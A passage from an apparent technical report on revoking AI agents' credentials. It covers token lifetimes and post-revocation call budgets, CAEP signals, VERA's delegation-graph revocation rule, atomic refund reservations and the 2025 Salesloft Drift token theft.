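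The payment service may store a reply and reuse it for a while, but never after the token expires. This saves time, though a revoked token still works while the service relies on the stored reply. Richer lets designers decide how long to reuse replies and notes that very sensitive systems can choose not to store them.

### How many calls get through

Let *v* be the number of calls the agent makes per second and *L* the number of seconds for which the payment service relies on a token or a stored reply. If someone revokes access at a random moment in that period, half of it remains on average, so the expected number of further calls is

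*v* · *L* / 2

For an agent that makes five calls a second, the numbers are as follows.

| What the payment service relies on | Further calls, on average | Further calls, at worst | Requests to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-contained token that lasts an hour | 9,000 | 18,000 | 1 |
| A self-contained token that lasts five minutes | 750 | 1,500 | 12 |
| A reply from the issuer, stored for ten seconds | 25 | 50 | 360 |
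| A new reply for every call | None, apart from calls in progress | None, apart from calls in progress | 18,000 |

These figures assume that the news of a revocation arrives instantly. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a budget for the worst case that includes the delay, δ:

*v* · (*L* + δ)

If the revocation takes two seconds to reach the server that answers the queries, the worst case for a ten-second reply rises from 50 calls to 60.

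The last column of the table shows one drawback of frequent queries. If each query takes 20 milliseconds, an agent that makes one at every call spends six minutes of each hour waiting. If the payment service stores replies for ten seconds, the wait falls to about seven seconds an hour. For a firm with 1,000 such agents, storing replies would reduce the queries sent to the issuer from 5,000 a second to 100.

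Short validity periods also make agents more dependent on the issuer. If the authorization server goes down and the payment service fails closed, an agent with a fresh one-hour token can work for another hour. If the payment service instead relies on replies from the server that are valid for ten seconds, all work stops within ten seconds. A firm that shortens the time a revoked agent can keep working therefore shortens the time a legitimate agent can work through an outage by the same amount.

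The number of further calls an agent can make also overstates the harm if the grant is narrow. An agent whose token covers one refund on order 4417 can make 9,000 more calls, but it can't pay out more than that one refund if the payment service enforces the limit. A firm could reasonably accept one-hour tokens for reading product manuals and require a new check for each refund.

### Signals between services

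A service can also have the issuer notify it of changes, so that it doesn't have to query the issuer at every call. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), an identity standards body, approved three final specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework covers how services send security messages to each other. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about changes to a session, and the third specification covers changes to an account's security.

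The sender and receiver can negotiate which kinds of event to share (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). Event delivery is asynchronous, so the agent's calls don't have to wait for it.

1. A device check finds that Dana's laptop no longer meets the firm's security rules.
2. The identity provider sends the payment service a "session revoked" message. An example from the OpenID Foundation identifies the user and the device and gives the reason and the time.
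3. The payment service ends Dana's session and refuses any token that depends on it, even though the token's signature is valid and it hasn't expired.

In step 3, the payment service must identify which of the agent's tokens depend on Dana's session. If the agent has its own identity, the message has to name the agent instead. CAEP allows for this, since a draft describes the parties as sharing "human or robotic users".

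The main weakness of signals is that receiving no message can mean either that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed. Test messages help, but short token lifetimes are still a sensible backup. Products from different companies also need to support the same features. The OpenID Foundation has written a profile of the minimum requirements, but its *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that in September the working group decided to revise the profile and restart the reviews.

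### Revocation when agents share a helper

When a firm revokes the access of an agent that has delegated work, it also has to decide which other agents lose access. Cutting off every agent that received authority from the first works if each agent has only one source of authority, but it can stop legitimate work if several agents share a helper.

Suppose the shop separately authorises a support agent and a billing agent, and each lets the same email agent write to the customer of order 4417. The manager then withdraws the support agent's delegation to the email agent. VERA, a design by Liu and colleagues, lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one valid chain of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point, here the shop. The email agent can therefore still write to the customer under the billing agent's delegation.

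| Delegation withdrawn | Chain that remains | Does the email agent keep access? |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent to email agent | Shop, billing agent, email agent | Yes |
| Billing agent to email agent | Shop, support agent, email agent | Yes |
| Both | None | No |

Let *G* be the graph of all delegations and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a valid chain connects to a starting point. If someone withdraws a set of delegations *R*, the agents that should lose access are

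*T* = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ *R*)

In words, these are the agents that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

The last row of the table is easy to get wrong. If a system checks each of the two withdrawals separately against the original graph, it finds both times that the email agent still has another chain, and combining the two results revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and it left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of cases. The mistake is most likely when a firm withdraws many delegations at once, as it might during an attack.

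Liu and colleagues also replayed withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In the 320 cases where an agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved its access, and the rule that cuts off everyone below never did. A rule that stopped at the boundary of one organisation made the opposite error, missing agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. These perfect scores follow from how Liu and colleagues defined a correct result. A more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent with several sources of authority, although the workloads were controlled tests and don't show how common this is in practice.

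The delegation graph has to track each permission separately. If the support agent gave the email agent access to order 4417 and the billing agent gave it access only to invoices, the email agent should lose access to the order but keep access to the invoices when the support agent's delegation ends.

VERA's rule also suits only policies where either source of authority is enough by itself. Under a policy that requires everyone's agreement, such as Silverlock's intersection of permissions, one withdrawal should end the access. If an attacker has taken over the email agent, the firm should revoke that agent's identity everywhere, however many chains remain.

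The rule determines who should lose access but not how the revocation is delivered. When a revocation arrives, a component can use signed records to check a proof of the result. This check took about 0.46 seconds for graphs of 2,000 agents and isn't repeated at every call. Until a component receives the revocation, it will still accept the old delegation.

### One refund and two agents

Even with a valid, unrevoked credential, an agent should not make a payment if another agent has already used up the limit. Otherwise, two helpers, each with permission for one refund, could pay Dana's customer twice.

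A shared counter prevents this only if checking the counter and reserving the refund happen as one indivisible step.

| Step | Check first, record later | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helper A sees that one refund remains | Helper A reserves the only refund |
| 2 | Helper B sees that one refund remains | Helper B asks for a refund and gets a refusal |
| 3 | Helper A pays 80 euros | Helper A pays 80 euros |
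| 4 | Helper B pays 80 euros | Nothing more happens |

Suppose helper A's request times out and the manager then revokes the grant. Helper A can't try again, but the manager still doesn't know whether the customer has the money.

What the broker can do next depends on the payment service. Zhou and Zhang distinguish three abilities that services may or may not have.

| Ability of the payment service | What it makes possible | What it doesn't settle |
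|---|---|---|
| Cancel a submitted request | Stop a refund that is still pending | What to do about a refund it has already paid |
| Recognise a repeated request | Try again without paying twice, if the grant still allows it | Whether the first request succeeded |
| Report what happened to a request | Decide whether to release the reservation | How to recover money already paid |

Until the broker can confirm the outcome, it has to keep or release the reservation. Releasing it could let helper B pay a second time, while keeping it could leave a customer waiting for money the service never sent. For refunds, keeping the reservation is probably better, provided someone checks the payment ledger before the end of the day.

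Agents also make repeated requests harder to recognise. An ordinary program usually resends a request with the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the 80 euros into two refunds of 40 or switching to another tool, so the new requests no longer share the old identifier. The broker should therefore control the identifier. In Zhu and Wang's design, the broker derives it from the underlying operation, and the provider must return it in its receipt.

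### What revocation can't undo

The effect of revoking an agent's access depends on what the agent has already done. If it hasn't yet read an order, revocation prevents the read. If it has, only controls on the data, such as labels or the Trust Ratchet, can stop it from passing the details on. Details it has already emailed to a stranger can't be recalled.

Requests that another service has accepted can also take effect after the agent's credential has expired or been revoked. If the agent has scheduled an email for tomorrow morning, revoking its token tonight may not stop the mail service from sending it. The manager has to cancel the email separately, if the mail service allows it.

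A later payment or refund may repair only part of the damage. Zhu and Wang consider an agent that buys a service and receives a credential for it. A refund returns the money but doesn't destroy the credential, so the broker must not treat the refund as proof that access has ended. An agent can also create new access without buying anything, for example by adding a user account. Revoking the agent's original credential leaves that account in place, so whoever cleans up has to check what the agent created as well as what it held.

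### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to take data from companies that had connected their customer records to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. The attackers got the tokens from Salesloft, not through any misbehavior by the AI.

The Record reports that Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June. They used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into either system or why the tokens were stored in the cloud environment.

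Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the investigation, give the following dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The earliest known use of the stolen tokens against customers of Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records |
| 9 August | The attackers use tokens for Drift Email to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
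| 18 August | The last known day of the Salesforce campaign, which may have continued longer |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens, and in response revokes them and disables the connection |

Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

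The investigators don't say how long the tokens had been valid before the theft. Kolhe (2026) writes in *Identity and Authorization* that they had remained active for months after the work they were for had ended. Kolhe leads an AI agent business at Okta, which sells identity products, and gives no evidence for this. The investigators' dates show that the Salesforce tokens remained usable for 12 days after the first known misuse. At five calls a second, that is enough time for about 5.2 million calls, far more than the 9,000 expected from a one-hour token after revocation. Noticing the theft sooner would have mattered more than making revocation take effect faster.

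Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens and could have used them to get new access tokens. Revoking access at one service also left others exposed. Eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working, Google was still finding misuse through another connection, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

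By then the attackers had exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials. Revoking the Drift tokens stopped further exports, but any password in the stolen records kept working until its owner changed it.
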